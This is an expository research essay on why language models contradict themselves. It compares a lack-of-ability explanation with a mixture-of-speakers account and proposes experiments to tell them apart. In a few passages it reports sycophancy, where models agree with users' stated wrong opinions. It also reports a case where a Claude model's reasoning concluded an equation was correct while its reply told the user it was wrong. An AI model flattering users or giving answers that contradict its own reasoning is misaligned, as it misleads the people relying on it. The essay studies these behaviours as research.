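# Why language models contradict themselves: experiments that test lack of ability against a mixture of speakers

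## Contradictions in language models and two explanations of them

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer many questions correctly, but they also contradict themselves. When a model is asked the same question twice, or two questions whose answers depend on each other, it sometimes gives answers that cannot both be true. There are two main explanations. One is that the model cannot reliably work out or recall the answer. The other is that it learned to write like many people who disagree, and it answers sometimes as one of them and sometimes as another.

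In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the correct answer is No, which the model gave in 198 of 200 runs. They then swapped the two names. The correct answer was now Yes, but the model still answered No in 126 of 200 runs. The paper prints a pair of replies. In the first, the model reasons correctly from hemispheres. In the second, it leaves out the hemispheres and argues that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

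The cause is less clear. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models lean towards Yes or No on certain types of question and then find arguments for that answer. They acknowledge that the changed wording may instead alter which facts the model recalls. Some models did give the same film two different release dates depending on how the question was worded. In other pairs of questions, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which recall cannot explain. Neither explanation includes the possibility that two different "people" were answering.

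### How a model arrives at an answer

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, written $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. The program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Because this draw, called sampling, is random, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

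How often two sampled answers conflict depends partly on a setting called temperature. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives Yes a probability of 0.7 and No 0.3. At temperature 1, two independent draws conflict 42% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.84 and 0.16, and conflicts fall to 26%. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the draws never conflict, even though the model's original probabilities are still 0.7 and 0.3.

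The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, adjusting it to assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which only predicts text. Given a question, a base model may answer it, add more questions, or continue a story in which someone asked it. Developers then train the base model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing the replies they prefer. This produces a post-trained model, the kind used in commercial chatbots.

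The first stage of training does not reward agreement between documents. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) points out that people wrote most web text, each with particular beliefs and a particular aim at the time. A single document is mostly consistent, but the collection as a whole is not. For example, one product reviewer loves the trousers and another wants a refund, and each review makes sense alone. To predict either review, a model has to infer from the opening words which sort of reviewer is writing. Andreas also gives the example of a sentence that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what someone with that belief would say next, even though the belief is rare and false.

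### Four things called inconsistency

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found definitions of consistency that cover different behaviour and sometimes conflict. To tell the two explanations apart, it is useful to define consistency narrowly, as how rarely a model contradicts itself on a stated set of questions. Consistency in this sense does not require the answers to be true, so a model that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is perfectly consistent on that question.

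Even in that narrow sense, four different things can vary.

The simplest test of consistency is resampling, which means drawing several answers to the same input. Strong models now do well on it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples 97.4% of the time on 77 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Small models did so on only 35–45% of a larger set of questions. But the strong models' few errors were identical in all five samples. Resampling cannot expose these repeated wrong answers, which are called self-consistent errors. Novikova and colleagues also warn that a high temperature can create disagreement by making the model produce tokens it would normally avoid.

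Paraphrasing is a harder test because it changes the wording but keeps the meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. The models switched between right and wrong answers on up to 23% of questions, or slightly more, but average accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

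Other questions differ in meaning but constrain each other's answers. For example, if a statement is true, its negation is false, and if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. The river and the salt flat are examples of this kind. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) also tests this kind, by rewriting 350 questions in ways such as double negation and the contrapositive (turning "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P"). GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right but was consistent across all versions of a question only 60.3% of the time. Recognising that two sentences are equivalent can take reasoning, so these rewritings are not just paraphrases.

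Finally, a model can contradict itself inside one conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated belief or behaviour after context has built up, whether or not anyone was trying to persuade it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 77.8% of a set of questions about chakras with no prior conversation, but none of them after a conversation about chakras. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. Some shifts are reasonable, such as when a user supplies new evidence or asks for a game in which every answer is the opposite of the truth.

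### Inability, or too many authors

The first explanation, capability deficit, is the usual explanation for a mistake: the model lacks the fact or reasons badly, so incidental details determine its answer. A model that guesses at random on yes/no questions will contradict itself on half of all repeated pairs. A model that has the relevant facts but retrieves them unreliably will contradict itself less often, and at a rate that varies with the wording. Faghih and colleagues favour this milder version. They found that models often answer a question correctly in at least one phrasing, and infer that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably. The strength of this evidence depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Random guessing on five rewordings of a yes/no question will produce at least one correct answer in 31 cases out of 32.

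The second explanation is the mixture of speakers. A speaker is the author or character whose text the model is in effect predicting, with that person's beliefs and skill. A speaker cue is anything in the input that suggests who is writing, such as a name, a source or repeated spelling mistakes. On this account, a model contradicts itself because it continues the text as different speakers in two contexts, or in two samples from one context, though each answer may be exactly what its speaker would say.

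The best-known version of this idea is *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022). It describes the model as a simulator, a general rule for how text unfolds, and the characters in the text as simulacra. The rule produces the characters but is not any of them. Janus's central observation is that the training objective rewards realism, and a realistic continuation of a foolish person's question-and-answer session contains foolish answers. A user who types a question therefore gets an answer to a slightly different question, which is what text would be likely to follow theirs. Janus quotes a Reddit user who got the correct answer after telling a model to simulate a "supersmart version of itself". One anecdote is not conclusive, but this is the right kind of observation because the problem stayed the same and only the apparent speaker changed.

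Shanahan and colleagues add an experiment that anyone with a chatbot can run. The player asks the bot to think of an object and plays twenty questions. When the player gives up, the bot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the bot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the bot doesn't settle on a single character to play either. In their view, a distribution of characters is compatible with the conversation at any moment, and each new token narrows it.

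If that is right, some contradictions are not errors. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, say this explicitly about base models that simulate people. If a model is given a few of a person's traits and writes as that person twice, the two runs may invent incompatible details, because many people fit a short description and each run has simulated a different one. Andreas concludes more generally that when a model is trained on authors with incompatible beliefs, the beliefs belong to the authors it models, and the model as a whole need not have any. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about what in an AI system might count as a mind, lists inconsistent behaviour among the key objections to attributing coherent mental states to the running model.

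All this fits base models best, but most people use models that have been post-trained. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) address these in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post for the AI company Anthropic. They argue that base models learn to simulate a huge number of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then mostly talk to. Kang and colleagues similarly describe post-training as a push towards a single, predictable voice. If this is right, post-training should reduce the contradictions that come from mixed speakers, but it need not eliminate them. A model with a uniform tone can still have unsettled opinions, and a long or emotional conversation can still pull it away from the Assistant.

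Marks and colleagues also discuss a case that seems to count against their view. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the equation holds, but told the user it was incorrect, then said it was correct after all and apologised. People seldom do this, so it is unclear whom the model would be imitating. Their best guess is that the model has conflicting expectations of one character, the Assistant, who is knowledgeable but also tends to say No to simple yes/no sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. This may be right, but it also shows how easily explanations based on characters can be stretched to fit a case, since a simple bias towards No explains the first wrong word just as well.

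Marks and colleagues do limit how flexibly their account can be applied. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it too, and the sentence on the page would be the same. The first case corresponds to a model that could have given the right answer but produced a speaker who errs, and the second to a model that lacks the ability. When chatbots miscounted the letter R in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues think the likely cause was lack of ability, and that the underlying model could not have given the right number either. They remain unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

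Shanahan and colleagues give an example that fits both explanations. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as the current champions. They describe the model as playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, but one could equally say that it lacks the fact. A single wrong answer or contradiction can't decide between such descriptions. An experiment has to change the speaker while keeping the problem fixed, or the reverse. Both causes may also be present in one model.

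### Why it matters which is right

If contradictions come from inability, more capable models should contradict themselves less, just as they make fewer mistakes of many other kinds. If contradictions come from imitation, greater capability need not help, and might even make models better at imitating confused people. In janus's words, "being smarter does not make you unable to predict stupid systems." A model's capability limits how skilled a speaker it can simulate, but it can still simulate less skilled ones.

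Comparing newer models with older ones does not easily show which explanation is right, because developers change several things at once. Newer models are usually larger, have had more post-training, and reason longer before answering. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that several kinds of inconsistency persist in even the largest models, including sycophancy, where an answer shifts towards what the user seems to believe. They blame training that scores each answer separately and so does not penalise inconsistency between answers. That diagnosis is compatible with both explanations, since such training would not penalise inconsistency whether it came from guessing or from switching speakers.

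The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If the model lacks ability, a developer would add knowledge or give it more room to reason. If it is imitating a mixture of speakers, the developer would hold it to one speaker through the prompt or post-training, and it may then give a correct answer it was already able to give.

In practice, the choice between the two explanations matters most for checks that compare a model's answers with each other. These checks can find a contradiction without anyone knowing the right answer, so they are most useful for questions that people cannot easily settle. If contradictions come from a lack of ability, the model cannot handle the question, and a sensible user would trust both answers less. If they come from a mixture of speakers, the speaker may simply have changed between answers, and one of the two may be the best the model can produce.

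Agreement between samples is harder to interpret. Suppose 70% of the speakers a model might simulate share some misconception, and the model draws a new speaker for each sample. A single sample is then wrong 70% of the time, and a majority vote over five is wrong 84% of the time, because voting favors the most common opinion. A model that simply errs 70% of the time would produce the same results, so the vote cannot show whether the model could have given a better answer. Pres and colleagues note that training models to pass such checks could also lead them to give answers so cautious that nothing ever contradicts them.

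## What each explanation predicts and how an experiment can tell them apart

If a model's answers come from a mixture of speakers, the probability of any answer is a weighted average. Each speaker would give that answer with some probability, and each speaker's weight is how probable that speaker is, given the question and the rest of the prompt:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{speakers}} p(\text{speaker} \mid \text{question}, \text{context}) \times p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{speaker})$$

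A speaker cue changes how much weight each speaker gets in the mixture. It should not change each speaker's answers, because a chemist who knows the boiling point of ethanol knows it whether or not the prompt mentions her degree.

Kang and colleagues write the same idea as an integral over an author's emotions, beliefs and goals, which training text seldom states. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum over a fixed number of experts. Its weights depend on the question, since a lawyer comments on legal questions more often than other people do. A question by itself is therefore a speaker cue.

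Kang and colleagues also let the context affect what a given speaker says. The formula here omits that effect, so using it means assuming that context matters only through what it reveals about the speaker. This is a strong assumption, and most of the ways an experiment can go wrong involve violating it.

Any set of answers to a single question fits some mixture of speakers. For example, one speaker who is right 55% of the time produces the same distribution of answers as a mixture of 55% speakers who are always right and 45% who are always wrong. The mixture explanation is therefore testable only if the same speakers recur across questions and can be identified by something other than their answers.

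### Two speakers or one unsure one

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about a common misconception as one of two equally likely speakers, an expert who is right 95% of the time or a novice who is right 15% of the time. If each sample draws a new speaker, the model is right 55% of the time. Two samples conflict when one is right and the other wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%, of pairs.

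When both answers come from the same speaker, they conflict 9.5% of the time for the expert and 25.5% for the novice. The average, 17.5%, is the within-speaker disagreement. The other 32 percentage points are between-speaker disagreement, which arises only because the speaker changes.

Variances split in the same way. Score a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and let $p_s$ be the probability that speaker $s$ is right and $\bar p$ the average over speakers. Then

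$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_s[p_s(1-p_s)] + \mathrm{Var}_s(p_s)$$

The left side is the total variance, 0.2475 here. The first term on the right is the variance within speakers, 0.0875, and the last is the variance between them, 0.16. About 65% of the variance therefore lies between speakers. (Each conflict rate is simply twice the matching variance.)

A model with only one speaker, who is unsure and right 55% of the time, has no variance between speakers, but two of its samples also conflict 49.5% of the time. Drawing more samples would measure the 55% more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two models, because both produce independent draws with the same probability of being right.

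Changing the temperature doesn't help either, because a contradiction that disappears at low temperature could have either cause. At temperature zero both models always give the right answer, since they give it a probability of 55% and the wrong one 45%. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on text from simulated experts whose errors were independent. At temperature 1 it was about as accurate as the experts. At temperature zero it answered over 80% of questions correctly after learning from 100 experts who each knew only a fifth of the facts. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that low temperature also lets a model outperform a single expert who sometimes answers at random.

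A cue about who is speaking can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a cue raises the expert's weight from 50% to 90%. The two-speaker model is then right 87% of the time, and 22.6% of pairs of its samples conflict. With an equally strong cue for the novice, it is right 23% of the time and 35.4% of pairs conflict. If each pair has one sample from each prompt, 70% of pairs conflict. A model with a single unsure speaker is right 55% of the time with either cue, and 49.5% of its pairs conflict in all three comparisons.

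Asking several questions in one document works on the same principle, because the early answers show who is speaking. If the speaker stays the same for two questions of this kind, the two-speaker model gets both right 46% of the time, compared with 30% for an unsure speaker whose errors are independent. The correlation between the two-speaker model's answers is 0.65, which equals the between-speaker share of the variance.

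The effect of a cue on accuracy equals the change in the weights multiplied by the difference in skill, here 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 points. It can therefore be zero either because the cue did not change the weights or because the speakers would have given the same answers. An experimenter who finds no effect needs separate evidence that the model detected the cue. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) includes such a check. Priest had models decide consumer complaints that two language models had rewritten in the styles of people of different ages, education and status. A model also judged which kind of person each text suggested, and outcomes differed more where it recognised the intended style.

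The between-speaker share depends on how much the speakers differ, so it is not a fixed property of a model. If the two speakers were right 60% and 50% of the time, the pooled rate would still be 55%, but only 1% of the variance would lie between them. Published shares vary almost as widely. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the persona assigned in the prompt explained 92.3% of the variance in models' scores on self-report questionnaires, prompt wording under 1%, and repeated conversations 6.8%. Priest estimates that writing-style effects that held up across two sets of rewrites made up 1.6% of the variation within a complaint. The first experiment assigned personas that differed in exactly what the questionnaires measured, while the second varied a style that should not have affected the decision. Neither figure measures how much of a model's everyday contradiction comes from changing speakers.

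A speaker who rarely appears can still account for much of the variance in a model's answers. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training makes one character, the Assistant, the main speaker. Suppose the expert in the example takes that role and produces 95% of the samples, while the novice produces the other 5%. The model is then right 91% of the time, and 37% of the remaining variance comes from the novice.

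### Predictions for four manipulations

In their pure forms, the two explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the apparent speaker, the difficulty of the problem or the size of the model, or tries to get a correct answer from the model after it has given a wrong one.

| Manipulation | Capability deficit | Mixture of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Change the speaker cue and keep the problem | Accuracy hardly moves. Answers conflict as often under one cue as across cues. | Accuracy follows the skill of the suggested speaker, up as well as down. Answers conflict more across cues than under one cue. |
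| Make the problem harder | Conflict rises under every cue as the model starts to guess. | Conflict is greatest where authors disagree, which may be on easy problems. |
| Enlarge the model | Accuracy rises and conflict falls under every cue. | Accuracy rises under an expert cue but not under a novice cue. Without a cue, conflict need not fall. |
| Try to recover the correct answer | Small changes bring out no more correct answers than guessing would. | A cue to a competent speaker brings out the correct answer reliably. |

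Andreas gives a small example of a speaker cue. The prompt describes Pat watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt calls Pat a physicist, GPT-3 writes that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 writes that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and adds that this is wrong. The physics and the model's knowledge of it are the same in both cases, but an experiment that scored only Pat's prediction would count the second as a mistake.

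A model that cannot solve a problem may guess differently each time, but it may also repeat one wrong answer. Contradictions can therefore become more common as problems get harder and then less common on the hardest ones, even if the speaker has no effect. This means that high agreement on very hard questions is not evidence against a lack of ability.

Across model sizes, the novice cue helps more than the expert cue to tell the explanations apart. Under both explanations, a larger model could do better when it writes as an expert. Only the mixture explanation predicts that it will keep making a novice's mistakes when cued to write as one, even when it is able to avoid them.

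These predictions apply best to base models. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context, so that only things like the speaker's goals still vary with it. If so, a subtle cue may have no effect on a chat model but a large one on its base model, so a null result in a chat model is weak evidence about why the base model contradicts itself.

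### When a correct answer is recoverable

The last row of the table depends on what it means for a model to be able to do something it has just failed to do. The developers of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, define a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. They give two kinds of evidence that would be sufficient to show this.

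One kind of evidence is that some technique gets the model to do the task. The technique may be a different prompt, fine-tuning (further training) on far less data than the original training used, or a direct change to the model's internals. It must draw on abilities the model already has rather than add new ones. The other kind is indirect evidence, where the model can do a second task that requires the ability to do the first. GPT-3's correction of Pat is an example, because a model cannot reliably correct a wrong prediction unless it has the right one available.

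The developers used the definition to argue that Codex could have written better code than it did after seeing buggy examples. They would call such a failure misalignment only if the model was also capable of telling when a user wants good code and when the user doesn't.

The weak point is the condition that a technique must not add new abilities, because that is often the very thing in dispute. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can perform identically before fine-tuning, and that both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the training put into the model:

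$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer to example $i$ using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits needed to encode the correct answer to a new example using the finished model's predictions. The difference, called excess description length, is the predictive information the model has absorbed from the training data.

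Suppose a model gives the correct answer to each yes/no question a probability of 55%, which is a loss of 0.86 bits per question. After ten examples, the probability rises to 95%, even on new questions, and the loss falls to 0.07 bits. The model has absorbed about eight bits from the examples. That is enough to pick out one speaker from a handful, but far too little to store the answers to hundreds of new questions, so the knowledge was probably already in the model. Eight bits could also encode a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer option. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule. The new questions should therefore include some on which the likely shortcuts fail.

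A model that guesses will eventually be right if it is given enough prompts, so trying many prompts makes correct answers look easier to recover than they are. Recovery is evidence of ability only if one prompt, chosen in advance, works across many questions and does better than asking again with the original prompt.

Reliable recovery shows that the model did not lack the answer altogether, but it does not establish the mixture, because a model that stores a fact and retrieves it poorly may also do better with a clearer prompt. Recovery supports the mixture only if a cue to a competent speaker works better than an equally clear prompt that suggests no particular speaker.

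Failure to recover an answer is even weaker evidence, since the right technique may not have been tried. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows an idea from research on children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or cannot hold back a response. Hu and Frank compared harder and easier ways of testing the same thing. To test grammar, they asked a model which of two sentences was more correct, and compared this with the easier method of checking which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Models did worse on the harder versions, and the gap was largest for small models and those with less training.

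### Crossing speaker, difficulty and size

The result of any single manipulation could have another explanation, so the most informative experiment combines them. In a fully crossed design, the experimenter gives every problem, easy and hard, to every model, small and large, under every speaker cue. As far as possible, the models should come from one family and have the same training data. The experiment should also include a neutral cue, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the expert cue helps or the novice cue hurts.

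The quantity of interest is the cue gap, which is accuracy under the expert cue minus accuracy under the novice cue. The design estimates whether this gap depends on difficulty and size. Suppose an experiment with four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, produced these invented accuracies:

| Model | Easy, expert cue | Easy, novice cue | Hard, expert cue | Hard, novice cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
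| Small | 80% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Large | 98% | 40% | 80% | 25% |

On easy problems, the accuracy gap between the two cues grows from 40 points in the small model to 58 in the large one, an increase of 18. On hard problems it grows from 0 to 55. The difference between those increases, 37 points, is the three-way interaction of cue, difficulty and size. The large model's extra ability therefore appears mostly when the prompt suggests a speaker who would have that ability. If inability were the whole explanation, accuracy would rise with model size but would not depend on the cue.

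The cue makes no difference to the small model's answers on hard problems, because the model cannot simulate an expert who solves problems that it cannot solve itself. On those problems, a mixture of speakers and a capability deficit produce the same results. An experiment therefore cannot tell them apart if it uses only problems the model cannot solve, or only problems so easy that every plausible speaker gets them right.

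The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. A drop from 99% to 90% is 9 points and a drop from 77% to 23% is 54, but both are drops of about 2.4 in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An experimenter who finds a larger cue gap on hard problems should therefore check that the gap is also larger in log odds. Log odds also allow finer measurements. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts that asked the same question and differed in exactly one attribute of the persona, such as its tolerance of risk, and measured how far that change shifted the model's log odds between two fixed answers.

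An experiment needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on its results. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) grouped questions by how long one reference model reasoned about them and compared models of several sizes on each group. They took at least 30 samples per question to estimate error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from varying answers. Thirty samples give an imprecise estimate for a single question, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points if the true rate is 55%, but sampling errors average out over many questions. Where possible, it is better to vary difficulty through the problem itself, for example by adding steps to a calculation.

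Priest's audit of complaints is an example of the variance split. Two models independently rewrote each complaint in 36 styles. A third, called Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, scored every version under all six orders of the answer options. Priest also rescored 1,000 identical texts to measure noise. Crossing these factors showed that most of the variation within a complaint came from which model rewrote it, from the particular paraphrase, and from option order and noise.

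Each rewriting model produced only one text per complaint and style, so part of the variation could be either an effect of that style on that complaint or an accident of phrasing. An experiment on speakers therefore needs at least two wordings of every cue. The 1.6% shows how easily a difference in wording can be mistaken for a difference between people, but it doesn't estimate how far models switch speakers, because Priest's cues identify the complainant and the mixture explanation concerns whoever is answering.

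### What can spoil the design

The most common problem, at least with chat models, is that a cue acts as an instruction. If a user tells a model to answer as a six-year-old, a wrong answer shows only that the model can play a child. Role prompts also exaggerate how much people differ. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 real survey respondents and asked the models 15 of the survey's attitude questions. The profiles explained 19% of the variance in the real people's answers, and the variance they produced in the models' answers was 2.4 to 3.2 times as large.

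Repeating the prompt restored little of the missing variety, adding only 12% of the variation among real people that the profiles left unexplained. A model that drew a new person to fit the profile each time should have varied much more, so the mixture formula describes this kind of role-play poorly. Base models with implicit cues give a cleaner test, because a skill rating in a header or the quality of the preceding text suggests an author without giving the model an instruction.

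Implicit cues about the author may also reveal the answer. A strong student's earlier solutions suggest that the author is competent, but they also demonstrate the method. A name can reveal the answer if the person is famous for a view on the question. The cue should come from a different subject, so that it conveys the author's general competence and nothing about the problem.

A cue may also lead the model to agree with someone. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), users stated a wrong opinion, and models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. That rate differed by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model between users who claimed to be beginners and users who claimed to be advanced. If an experimenter put a novice's name and a novice's wrong opinion in the same prompt, accuracy would drop a lot, but nearly all of the drop might come from the opinion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context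 Updating?* (2026) describes a way to isolate the user's influence. It attributes the same false statement to different sources, then has the user and an outside source endorse different wrong answers.

Cues that suggest low skill, such as misspellings or bugs, also make the input unusual, and a model may handle unusual input badly. The developers of Codex thought this unlikely to matter much, because the bugs they used were of a kind common in the public code that Codex had learned from. Researchers can test this more directly by damaging the text in a way that gives no clue about its author, as a bad scan would. They can also check whether an expert cue raises accuracy above the neutral level, which unfamiliar input could hardly do.

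Sometimes the task changes between variants of a prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the variants to share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring, because otherwise the variance between them does not measure one thing. Asking the expert to explain each step but letting the novice answer in one word breaks this rule, because the expert gets more room to reason. Even careful rewriting can alter the facts. When two models checked a sample of Priest's rewrites, one flagged changes that could affect the decision in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%.

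Hu and Frank's result points to a problem with comparisons across model sizes. Suppose the expert cue is a long biography and the novice cue is a single line. Reading the biography and keeping to it is an extra demand, which hurts a small model's performance more than a large one's. The benefit of the expert cue would then seem to grow with model size, as the mixture explanation predicts, even though a mixture of speakers didn't cause the growth. Cues of equal length and form avoid this problem.

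Choosing questions by whether the model answered them correctly can make a useless cue seem to have an effect. If the experimenter collects the questions the unsure speaker got wrong and asks them again with an expert cue, it will get 55% right even if the cue does nothing, because it would have got 55% right without the cue. If the experimenter starts with the questions it got right, the same cue will seem to lower accuracy from 100% to 55%. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the questions before seeing any answers, or by asking a comparison group of questions again without the cue.

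Human authors make more mistakes on hard problems, so a perfect imitator would show more errors and more disagreement as problems got harder, just as a model of limited ability would. The experiment's design cannot remove this confound from the training data, but it can include questions that are hard for the model and not for the people who write about them, or the reverse. A popular myth about nutrition is easy to look up, but many authors repeat it. The birthplace of a minor astronomer is hard for a model to recall, but the few people who write about it mostly get it right. If models contradict themselves mainly on questions like the myth, that favours a mixture of speakers, and if they do so mainly on questions like the birthplace, that favours a lack of ability.

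### Where the explanations overlap

Both explanations can be true at once, partly because inferring who is speaking is itself an ability. Andreas quotes a GPT-3 passage whose narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and also that she always made it for them when they were a child. Here a lack of ability produced what looks like two speakers, because the model failed to keep one speaker's story consistent. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes of this kind even if it is still a mixture, so improvement with size is not by itself evidence against the mixture.

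Choosing a suitable speaker is also a skill. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on two experts can outperform both by selecting between them only if each expert tends to write more about the questions they answer better than the other. When that holds, a model that infers the right speaker from the question gives better answers than either expert would alone. A wrong answer may therefore come from picking the wrong speaker for the question.

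A third possibility is that the model is sensitive to wording or has no settled answer. The chatbot that played twenty questions without choosing an object had no settled answer, and the prompt and training may also leave some factual questions unsettled. The variance must then be split into three parts: between speakers, between wordings for one speaker, and between samples with the same wording.

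An experiment with one wording per cue cannot separate the first two parts, and Zhou and colleagues show that this is risky. They fitted relationships between persona effects under one wording and used them to predict the effects under a new wording. In all six deployed models they tested this way, the predictions were significantly worse than those from relationships fitted afresh. Measurements of within-speaker disagreement have a similar weakness, because many different people fit a cue such as "a novice". Kang and colleagues recommend using long life stories to hold a base model to roughly one person.

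If a new wording makes the model write as a different speaker, such as a novice, it should shift the answers to many questions at once towards the mistakes that novices make. If the model is merely sensitive to wording, the same change should improve some answers and worsen others, and the errors should not match those of any particular kind of person.

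## Models trained on texts whose authors are known

Nobody knows which speakers an ordinary language model has learned or what each of them believed, so any account of its mixture of speakers is partly a guess. Researchers can avoid this guesswork by training a model on text whose authors they have recorded or invented. They then know which disagreements were in the training text and what a perfect imitator would write.

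### Giving the model a speaker

The idea that mixed speakers cause contradictions is older than today's chatbots. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) trained a dialogue model on about 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. The model answered Los Angeles when asked where it lived, Madrid when asked in which city, and England when asked in which country. Depending on the wording, it also gave its age as 16 or 18 and its subject as psychology or English literature. Random sampling did not cause these contradictions, because the program searched for the most probable reply instead of drawing one. Li and colleagues attributed them to that search. The most probable reply is in effect a consensus of everyone in the training data, and the consensus for one wording need not fit the consensus for another.

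They addressed this by telling the model who was speaking. They gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned during training and received as an extra input at every word of a reply. Nobody labelled the users' ages or home towns. Users who wrote alike ended up with similar vectors, so the model could infer that a user who sounded British lived in the UK, even if nobody had ever asked that user where they lived.

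The vectors helped a little. Perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting real text, dropped from 47.2 to 42.2. To measure consistency, Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions with linked answers, such as which country and which city the user lived in, and collected the new model's answers for 20 random users per pair. Human judges compared these with the original model's answers. Excluding ties, they found the new model more consistent in 56.7% of cases, where two equally good models would each score about 50%. They found the new model clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases and the original clearly more consistent in 1.6%. Because the judges only compared the two models, we can't tell from these figures how many contradictions disappeared.

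Some contradictions remained even when the speaker stayed the same. With one user's vector, the model's replies consistently described someone who was 18, came from England, lived in London and studied business. With another's, the replies described someone who lived in Jakarta but came from England and who had majored in business but studied psychology, and they gave two different ages. The reply about England matches the original model's reply to the same question word for word, which suggests that the user's vector had not fully overridden the consensus. Lack of knowledge is another possible cause. The users had taken part in an average of about 92 conversational turns each, and many had probably never mentioned what they studied, so the model would have had to guess. The experiment cannot separate these two causes.

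### Working out who is writing

Li and colleagues told their model who was speaking. Andreas tested whether a model can infer this by itself, using an invented encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A-type authors believe one set of propositions and B-type authors believe another. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including propositions that contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. The three types write equal shares of the encyclopedia.

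Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without telling it who wrote them, then had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. The network had reproduced the mixture almost exactly. Two of its articles picked at random would match different types of author about two thirds of the time.

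The network also kept track of the author within an article. A probe (a simple classifier) identified the type of author from the network's internal activations at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. This is close to the best possible accuracy if each token is one proposition and the two belief sets are equally large and do not overlap. An O-type author will draw the first five propositions from a single set about one time in 16, and that opening can't be distinguished from one by an A-type or B-type author. Since O-type authors write a third of the articles, even the best possible classifier would be wrong about 2% of the time.

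Reading a property from activations does not prove that the network uses it, so Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average of its states on A-type articles. The network then wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time and as an O-type author otherwise.

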